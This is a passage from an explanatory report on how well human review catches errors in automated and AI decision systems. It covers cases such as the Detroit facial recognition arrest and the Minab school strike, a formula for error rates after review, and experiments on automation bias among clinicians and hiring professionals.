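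Review is also weakest where the product would be most attractive, in hospitals with less cancer expertise. IBM promoted Watson as a way to bring these hospitals the expertise of a leading cancer centre. A specialist in New York could tell when a recommendation departed from good practice, but a general doctor with no cancer specialist nearby would have had less reason to doubt it. Bainbridge described the same problem with plant operators.

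No court or regulator ended the product. IBM lost interest in much of its health business and in January 2022 agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics operations to an investment firm.

### Facial recognition in Detroit

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A facial recognition search using blurry images from the shop's cameras linked the thief to a photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in the suburb of Farmington Hills. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters. Metro Times reported that they held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded detention centre, where he had to sleep on a cement floor.

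Several people could have stopped the arrest. An examiner chose Williams's photograph from the results and sent it to Detroit's police with a notice that it was not a positive identification. A detective then put it in a set of six photographs and showed them to a security contractor, who had watched the shop's video but had not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams, and a magistrate approved the arrest warrant. In *Williams v. City of Detroit*, its account of the lawsuit that followed, the ACLU alleges that the detective left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak the evidence was.

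These checks were not independent, though they looked it. The EFF, a digital rights group, points out that facial recognition finds people who look like the suspect. If the police put such a person straight into a line-up, a witness may well choose him because of that resemblance. The contractor's choice therefore added little evidence beyond the software's match, but it made the case look stronger to the magistrate.

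The software returns the closest faces in its database whether or not the culprit is in it, a weakness no examiner could remove. It is also less accurate with dim, blurred or partly hidden faces, so it was arguably the wrong tool for the shop's images.

A diligent detective could still have prevented the harm. Detectives can check where a suspect was at the time, look at phone records or interview him before seeking a warrant, and the theft of the watches did not require a quick arrest. Williams had spent a night in custody before detectives questioned him. When he held the shop's picture next to his face, one of them remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

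In June 2024 the city settled without admitting liability and paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement terms, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), change the review and the conditions under which the police may use the software.

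- **Use:** The police may search only for suspects in robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults, homicides and the most serious home invasions. They may search only still images and must reject images of unsuitable quality.
- **Checking the match:** A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on any lead. The report must list anything about the image that could make the result less reliable, and warn that a result "will always be false" if the suspect is not in the database.
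- **Line-ups:** Before showing photographs to a witness, the police need independent, reliable evidence against the suspect. The witness must have seen the suspect in person. An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect presents them one at a time, and none may come from facial recognition.
- **Arrests:** A match plus a line-up identification is no longer enough. The police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers.
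- **Accountability:** Prosecutors receive the reports on the search. The department must audit arrests from 2017 to 2023 that followed a match and tell the prosecutor about any that lacked independent evidence. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, during which the police may not propose weakening these protections.

Under the new limits, the police could not have run the search in Williams's case, because theft from a shop is not on the list. That protection does not depend on anyone noticing a bad match. The rules on line-ups and arrests still rely on people, but those people have evidence that the software did not produce, which the reviewers in Williams's case lacked.

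The agreement leaves some doubt about how well the new reviewers will work, because a second examiner who looks at the same two faces may make the same mistake as the first. The department must report each year on the technology's effectiveness, including lawsuits and the number of cases it helped with. Those figures would not show how often examiners approve a false match that later police work exposes.

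### Who took the blame?

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes in the final minutes, which were the easiest to see because the operators were the last people to touch the system. But the design of the controls and the automation had helped to confuse the operators.

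Tschider describes a legal counterpart, in which the human in the loop shields the company from liability. If a person had the final say, the company can argue that this person's choice caused the harm and that its own decisions about data, training and testing were too remote from it. Contracts often also limit the company's liability to the organisations that license its AI. Tschider wants the law to focus more on "the humans outside the loop", the people who make the decisions about data, training and testing.

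The Uber crash fits both accounts. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable for the pedestrian's death but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Yet Uber's programmers were responsible for the software's late warning.

The Detroit case partly fits this pattern. The police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed Williams's arrest on sloppy investigative work, despite his own admission about the software's error rate. Blaming the detective made it easier to keep the software. But Williams sued the city and the police chief as well as the detective, and alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition when it arrested him. In the settlement, the city paid Williams and changed its rules.

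The other cases fit the idea of a crumple zone less well. In the Watson slides, the blame was placed on the people who had trained the system, not the doctors who used it. The royal commission on Robodebt severely criticised ministers and senior officials, not the staff who handled the debts. In their most automated periods, Robodebt and MiDAS had so few reviewers that there was hardly anyone to take the blame for the system. The blame fell first on the people accused of owing money, because both agencies treated a missing reply as a reason to proceed against them, and investigators corrected this years later.

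Individual reviewers are sometimes negligent, however. The detective in Detroit had the power and the time to look for other evidence. The Uber driver's job was to watch the road. If every failure of review were blamed on design, reviewers would have less reason to take care, and someone like Williams could not hold a careless official to account.

A fair way to judge a reviewer is to ask whether a competent person with the same information, time and authority would have caught the error. The detective does badly by this standard. A Michigan clerk who had only the agency's figures and an unanswered questionnaire would do much better, and so would an Australian officer whose department had told staff to accept averages. But even if a reviewer was negligent, the organisation may be at fault too. A city that lets detectives use unreliable matches without a policy should expect some of them to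 be careless.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but officials have told several news organisations that its forces hit the school.

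The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a platform by the software company Palantir that uses AI to combine intelligence and help prepare targets. Much of what is publicly known about its role comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. Military databases still listed the school's site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the base since about 2017. Staff entered this record into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output included the site as a recommended target for the first day.

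The officials said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and, for unclear reasons, expected it to flag old or contradictory records. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

CNN's sources put more of the responsibility on commanders. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Both accounts could be true, since commanders could not learn from a warning about an old record that the building was now a school. But the accounts suggest different failures: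 staff relying too much on software to find stale records, or commanders dismissing its warnings because they distrust it or do not want to wait.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Maven still cannot correct outdated information in the military's databases.

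Officials have repeatedly cited the human decision as the safeguard. Less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose AI model Claude reportedly worked with Maven, made a similar argument. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, but said that even a role in the strike would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human kept the final decision.

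A human may well have made that decision, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed one had, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But someone who approves a strike from a record that lists the site as a naval base has little chance of discovering that it is a school. More than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, and according to Torpey, this pace left less time for further checks. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the launch.

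A careful analyst with enough time could probably have found the school from public sources. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether anyone was assigned to look for it, who approved the target, what the approver saw, or whether Maven's recommendation changed the decision. Claude's role, if any, is also unknown. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. As of early July, according to Cohen, it had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and a US official said the internal investigation was meant to replace that review.

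## How many errors can review remove?

Even if Michigan's staff had dismissed most of the false fraud accusations in their files, many innocent people would have remained accused. For any yes-or-no decision, whether the system uses AI or fixed rules, three numbers determine the share of decisions that are still wrong after review. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

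In a hypothetical agency, software approves or refuses 10,000 benefit claims, and an officer checks every decision. The software gets 20 per cent of them wrong. The officers catch 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 5 per cent of the correct ones. These rates are invented; experiments give a better idea of real ones. The officers correct 800 of the software's 2,000 errors and miss 1,200. They also get 400 of the 8,000 correct decisions wrong, so the agency ends up with 1,600 errors.

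Every remaining error is either a wrong output that the officers missed or a correct one that they spoiled. As a share of all decisions, the missed errors come to e(1 − c) and the spoiled decisions to (1 − e)f. Therefore:

Error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if the officers correct more decisions than they spoil, so e × c must be larger than (1 − e) × f. Here they correct 8 per cent of all decisions and spoil 4 per cent, so review lowers the error rate by 4 percentage points.

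### When review adds errors

Suppose the agency improves the software until it gets only 3 per cent of claims wrong, and the officers work exactly as before. They now correct 120 of the 300 errors, but they also wrongly change 5 per cent of the 9,700 correct decisions, which adds 485 errors. The agency ends up with 665 errors, more than twice as many as if nobody had checked. Even if the officers caught all 300 of the software's errors, the 485 they introduced would still leave the agency with more errors than it would have without review.

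The break-even point is where the software's error rate, e, equals f ÷ (c + f), which is about 11 per cent for these officers. Their review reduces errors above that rate and increases them below it. The improved software is still better than the poor software with review, because it produces 300 errors without any review, compared with 1,600.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for AI models that revise answers. If 75 per cent of the original answers are right, the catch rate must be more than three times the false override rate for revision to help. If 95 per cent are right, it must be more than 19 times as high. In one test, an AI model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers, a catch rate of about 40 per cent, but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones.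 When the two models swapped roles, the new solver started with far more wrong answers. It corrected 263 of them and spoiled only 10 right ones.

An agency that wants a very low error rate needs very good reviewers. To cut errors from 2,000 to 200, or 2 per cent of 10,000 decisions, officers must catch 90 per cent of the errors and never change a correct decision. If they wrongly change 5 per cent of the correct decisions, they cannot meet the target, because those changes add 400 errors, twice the limit.

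A catch rate therefore means little without the false override rate. An officer who reversed every decision would catch all 2,000 errors and create 8,000 new ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test of how well people work with AI "rewards suspicion" if it scores only the errors they find. The agency has to measure both rates, preferably on its own claims before launch.

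### How an average hides a flaw

The officers catch 40 per cent of errors on average, but they may catch a much smaller share of the errors that a flaw produces. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 errors affect 1,000 claimants with irregular earnings, whose files contain no payslips. The officers have little to compare the software's decisions with, so they catch only 60 of these errors (10 per cent) and miss 540. They catch 740 of the 1,400 errors among everyone else, which brings the total to 800, still 40 per cent of all errors.

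After review, 56 per cent of claimants with irregular earnings have a wrong decision, compared with under 12 per cent of everyone else. These figures include correct decisions that officers changed to wrong ones. Review cut the overall error rate from 20 to 16 per cent, but it barely reduced the flaw's effect on claimants with irregular earnings, whose share of all errors rose from 30 to 35 per cent. A manager who sees only the overall rate will think that the officers are coping.

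An average may also predict next year's results poorly, because the mix of claims can change. In Reitich's study of AI models and arithmetic problems of varying difficulty, correction rates pooled across all the problems could give poor predictions when the mix changed. Separate rates for each level of difficulty gave better predictions.

### Adding a second reviewer

Adding a second officer can double the work of review while removing few errors overall, because the second officer also introduces new ones. Suppose that the second officer is as accurate as the first and checks every claim without seeing the first one's conclusions, and that the agency changes a decision if either of them objects. If their mistakes are independent, the second officer catches 40 per cent of the 1,200 errors that the first one missed, which leaves 720. But the two officers together wrongly change 780 correct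 decisions, compared with 400 for one officer. The total number of errors therefore falls only from 1,600 to 1,500.

Even that small gain depends on the officers missing different errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two AI models that check the same claims, and it also applies to people. If each checker misses a share m of the errors, both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m), where ρ, the correlation between their misses, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both miss exactly the same errors. For the two officers, m is 60 per cent, so both miss between 36 and 60 per cent of the errors. If they miss exactly the same errors but still spoil correct decisions independently, 780 in all, the agency ends up with 1,980 errors, almost as many as the software made alone.

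Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate such correlations, because a plant may depend on one person noticing another's mistake. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes the five levels of dependence in a 1983 handbook still used in the field. At the "high" level, a second person who would normally miss 60 per cent of errors misses 80 per cent of those the first person missed. Both officers would then miss 960 of the 2,000 errors, and the agency would do better with one officer. The handbook gave no documented basis for its levels, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the benefit of a second officer can disappear.

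In some tasks a second person helps a great deal. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people, mostly students, to search images resembling mammograms for a rare target letter. Individuals found about 40 per cent of the targets. Pairs who worked separately found 71 per cent between them, slightly more than would be expected from two independent searchers. In another experiment, the second person could see the first person's marks and spent less time on each image than the first, but pairs still did better than people working alone. In both experiments, pairs also raised more false alarms.

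The letters were visible, though, and several participants found each one, so people missed them mainly through haste or bad luck. A second look is well suited to catching such misses. It helps the claimants with irregular earnings much less, because the second officer reads the same file, which contains no payslips.

A shared misunderstanding has the same effect. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that checked counts from a satellite catalogue. They used different languages and data structures, and they agreed on seven published counts. Three of the counts were wrong, one more than four times too high, because both programs relied on the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes. Two officers who follow the same mistaken guidance will also agree, and their agreement will look just as convincing.

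The second officer needs different evidence from the first. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) advise nuclear analysts that a new crew or a long delay does not guarantee independence, since a whole organisation can share a mistaken picture of events. New information can correct that picture if people do not explain it away. Telephoning the employer is therefore a more useful check than rereading the file.

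AI models share blind spots too, so an agency that uses AI as the second checker instead may still miss errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairing models from different families made their errors less alike but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim, which depended more on each model's accuracy. They also cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes.

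### The cost in time

Checking all 10,000 claims once, at ten minutes each, takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for a full-time officer. With the poor software, the agency spends more than four hours on checking for each net error removed. With the improved software, the same amount of checking makes the agency's decisions worse.

Whether the software still saves time depends on how long the decision took without it. If officers need 15 minutes to decide a claim from scratch, 10,000 claims take 2,500 hours, and the software with review saves about 830. But the officers change 1,200 decisions, and if they decide each of those claims afresh, the saving falls by 300 hours. If they have to obtain payslips and telephone employers to catch more errors, the check can easily take 15 minutes too, and the agency is then paying for software that saves no time.

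*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model that assumes each additional check finds fewer errors and takes more effort. A worker catches the obvious mistakes first, then has to recalculate the result or consult an expert to find the rest.

Checking time also limits how much time a system can save, however good it is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an output. If they review every output, they can work at most 3.7 times as fast as before, even with an AI that produces perfect work instantly.

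The best way to reduce the time spent on review is to check fewer cases and choose them well. Suppose the agency can identify 2,000 claims that contain 1,200 of the errors. If officers check only those, they correct 480 errors and wrongly overturn 40 correct decisions. That leaves 1,560 errors, slightly fewer than when they checked every claim, and takes a fifth of the time. The error rate among the other 8,000 claims is 10 per cent, just below the break-even point, so checking them would add more errors than it removed.

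*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this kind of targeting for SNAP, the US food benefit programme, where caseworkers make the original decisions. Reviewers can use statistical risk scores to choose which cases to open, but the scores don't show where in a case the error might be. In the simulation, an AI model also flagged specific discrepancies, such as wages that did not match a payslip. Bringing a typical state's payment errors below 6 per cent cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with both the scores and the AI's flags.

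Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that reviewers need five minutes to check an AI flag and correct 80 per cent of the real errors they check that way. In an ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, they were assumed to need ten minutes and correct 50 per cent. The ordering stayed the same under many changes to these numbers, but nobody has measured them in practice, and the simulated reviewers never make a correct payment wrong. The AI also cannot flag errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Massachusetts had so many of these errors that AI flags alone could not bring the state below the threshold.

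### Where the formula is too simple

The example keeps c and f fixed while the software improves, but people change how they check as errors become rarer. Cymek describes the "low-prevalence effect", in which people who search for something rare miss it more often. Officers who caught 40 per cent of errors when one decision in five was wrong may catch a smaller share when one in 33 is wrong. Review of the improved software would then produce even worse results than in the example.

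The share of errors that reviewers catch in a quiet week may not hold in a busy one. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on hospitals that require two nurses to check a medicine. Nurses skipped or rushed the second check when they were busy, or when they trusted themselves and their colleagues.

The false override rate can also depend on what reviewers see. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI reviewers, predicts that reviewers will reject more correct recommendations when the explanations are longer, because reviewers will have more to verify.

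In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer searches for errors until further looking is no longer worth the time. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but ten hours to sort out if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if the system is wrong more than about 0.85 per cent of the time. Above that point, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks harder when the system is worse, so the error rate after review is about 0.85 per cent however good or bad the system is. Improving the system within that range would save this reviewer time but would not reduce the final number of errors.

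That result is much more hopeful than the 10,000 claims, but it leaves out false overrides and depends on reviewers knowing how often the system fails. Lijo tested what happens when they don't, using an AI model to review AI-written financial briefs, 30 per cent of which contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told that only 3 per cent of the briefs were wrong, it usually checked nothing, and errors remained in 22.5 per cent of them. People may respond differently, but an agency that overstates its software's accuracy to its officers takes the same risk.

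Officers may also check too little because most of the consequences of a mistake fall on the agency rather than on them. In the model by Huang and colleagues, even unbiased workers can reasonably decide to skip checks that their employer would want. A small difference in skill can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all.

The formula also counts every error equally, although a wrong refusal may leave a family without money for food and a wrong approval may cost the agency only one small payment. With the improved software, officers introduce about four errors for each one they correct, so review could still be worthwhile if the errors they correct are more than four times as harmful as the new ones.

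Reversing a wrong yes-or-no output always gives the right answer, but when the system calculates an amount, an officer who spots a wrong figure may replace it with another wrong figure.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Two experienced officers may disagree about whether a claimant is too ill to work without either being plainly mistaken. The agency can still count how often officers depart from the software's decision, but it cannot work out e, c or f until it decides whose judgement to treat as correct.

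## How well do people catch AI errors in experiments?

In the hypothetical benefits agency, officers caught 40 per cent of the software's errors and wrongly changed 5 per cent of its correct decisions. Researchers can measure such rates by giving people AI outputs they know to be right or wrong. In three experiments, clinicians caught between about 20 and 45 per cent of the AI's errors, so the assumed 40 per cent was somewhat optimistic. The assumed 5 per cent was optimistic too, because in two of those experiments clinicians often gave a wrong answer even when the AI had suggested the right one.

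### Doctors and planted errors

Some primary care doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, which the doctors could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of them, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

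This is close to ordinary review, because most of the drafts were sound and the doctors had to decide which ones to change. But 20 doctors and four errors give only 80 chances to catch an error, and one unusually subtle error would account for a quarter of them.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, whereas AI checkers catch omissions less often. They asked AI models to check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The models usually gave a note a lower score if it contained an added or altered fact, but did little better than chance if a fact was missing. Making a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions.

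A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) provides the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

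| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall error rate if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column follows from the other two. The "AI" suggestions for the last 40 mammograms were wrong 30 per cent of the time. The less experienced radiologists were wrong more often than that, and the most experienced only slightly less often. If only 5 per cent of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved in the same way, even the most experienced would have been wrong about 20 per cent of the time.

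In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed autism in children with the help of an AI tool. They were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it did not. The tool clearly influenced them, yet they rejected or overlooked many of its correct suggestions. They felt somewhat more confident when the tool was on, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their confidence did not match the tool's accuracy.

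Neither set of figures shows how the same people would have done on the same cases without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice made them much more accurate, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. So some reviewers who would have found the right answer alone give it up after seeing a wrong one.

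People may not notice when AI makes them less accurate. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so the ratings showed that AI had changed their answers but not whether it had improved them. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether a tool helps them will have the same problem.

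Experimenters choose how often the AI is wrong, and they usually choose a high rate so that a short session contains enough errors to study. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22 per cent of the drafts. Some products may have a similar error rate in practice. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI tools that write clinical notes and found at least one verified failure in 31 per cent of 565 notes. For more accurate systems, the experiments probably overstate what reviewers catch, because rare errors are easier to miss. But participants also have less reason to be careful than doctors whose mistakes will reach real patients, which would make the experiments understate what reviewers catch.

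### Doctors working with language models

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to bad advice, but a good system mostly gives good advice. Other trials measure doctors' overall performance when they use a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, without planting errors in its output.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could use a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources such as reference works, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

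One possible explanation was that the doctors did not know how to get useful answers from the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore instructed GPT-4 themselves. They told it to analyse each case independently, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, and comment on the disagreements. They then randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see the model's analysis either before or after writing their own. The doctors who saw it first scored 85 per cent on average. The others averaged 75 per cent before they saw it and 82 per cent afterwards.

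The model alone had a mean score of 87 per cent and a median of about 90. According to the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), neither group of doctors differed significantly from the model, but the trial could easily have missed a real difference because the model's score came from only 30 answers. The trial is good evidence that the model helped the doctors but provides no evidence that the doctors improved on the model, which an organisation needs to know if it wants them to correct the model's mistakes.

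The doctors who gave their answers first could revise them after reading the model's opinion. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A third of these doctors never asked the model a question or challenged it, yet all of them changed something in their answers. On the same parts of the test, the doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second. Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's may protect them from its errors, but it can reduce the benefit when the AI is usually right.

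The doctors' diagnoses also influenced GPT-4. The researchers had told it to do its own analysis first, but its list still included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases where it had received them, compared with 3 per cent where it had not. A model that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore a poor source of an independent second opinion.

Newer models and training in AI have not removed the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Doctors who also saw a reliability rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, which suggests that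 the doctors without ratings missed errors they were capable of catching.

Cardiologists had more success in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI model called AMIE. General cardiologists reported that 6.5 per cent of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or things the model had made up. They usually identified these hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. Some of the hallucinations were easy to check, such as a feature of a heart scan that did not appear in the patient's information. But because the cardiologists reported the hallucinations themselves, the 6.5 per cent figure excludes any they missed.

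Most randomised trials in this field use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes. The writer of a case has already chosen the facts, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find them by questioning and examining the patient. The doctor may then learn information the model lacks, but a wrong suggestion can also do harm in another way, by affecting which questions the doctor asks.

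### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes to represent work. To represent borrowing, they received money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to give back.

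The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third received recommendations from a generic model, a third from a fair one, and a third received none. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more money. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

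The warning did not make the professionals more cautious. They followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used a fair model. When they used a generic one, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair models did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet the professionals did not follow either kind of model closely. Even when a model's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say that they did not observe automation bias. But the models' slight influence, repeated in the same direction over thousands of choices, was enough to reverse which gender the professionals favoured.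 A manager who saw how often they rejected the recommendations might have concluded that the review was working.

The experiment tested whether the professionals would resist advice that was profitable but discriminatory. It does not give a catch rate, because the generic models' recommendations were not wrong in the ordinary sense. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following their model, whichever kind they had. In interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

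Personal prejudice also affected the choices. Earlier studies had found that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. In this experiment, professionals who said they preferred a particular gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly. But this tendency was equally strong whether they used a fair model, a generic model or no model, so the AI's bias added to their own without changing it.

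EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Only a few euros were at stake in the experiment, whereas a real recruiter would meet the applicants and have to obey discrimination law. But this bias should have been unusually easy to resist, because the researchers had warned the professionals about it and the screen showed it in every recommendation. Reviewers at work may have to infer a bias from many cases.

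People can also lose the benefit of a good AI system by distrusting it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on a common measure, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical would probably make their decisions worse.

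### Do explanations help?

Rules on human review often call for the reviewer to understand how a system reached its output. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment could see how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted for or against each applicant, but they still followed the discriminatory models as readily as the fair ones.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe two similar results from 2023. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not solve the problem. Umerenkov and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

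Practice may not help either. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after being told how it worked and using it for several rounds.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first, or even worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. Yet the doctors tended to rate these biased answers neutrally or negatively, so they seem to have noticed a problem they could not correct.

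An explanation of a wrong answer usually gives reasons to believe it, so it helps a reviewer only if they can check it against something else. For example, if software refuses a benefit and cites a payslip from March, an officer can look at the payslip, but they have nothing to look at if it cites a "high-risk profile".

The effect also depends on who reads the explanation. Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI help with diagnosing skin conditions. Participants saw either the model's prediction and confidence alone, or similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or a written explanation (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*). The explanations affected clinicians and lay people differently, so experiments with lay participants are an unreliable guide to how explanations will work for trained staff.

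### When the system is better than the reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known synthesis in the field, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's AI models existed. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

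These averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations lower than the AI alone.

Two tasks from one research project show the difference. In both, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. Adding people therefore cut the error rate from 27 to 10 per cent for birds, but raised it to 31 per cent for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

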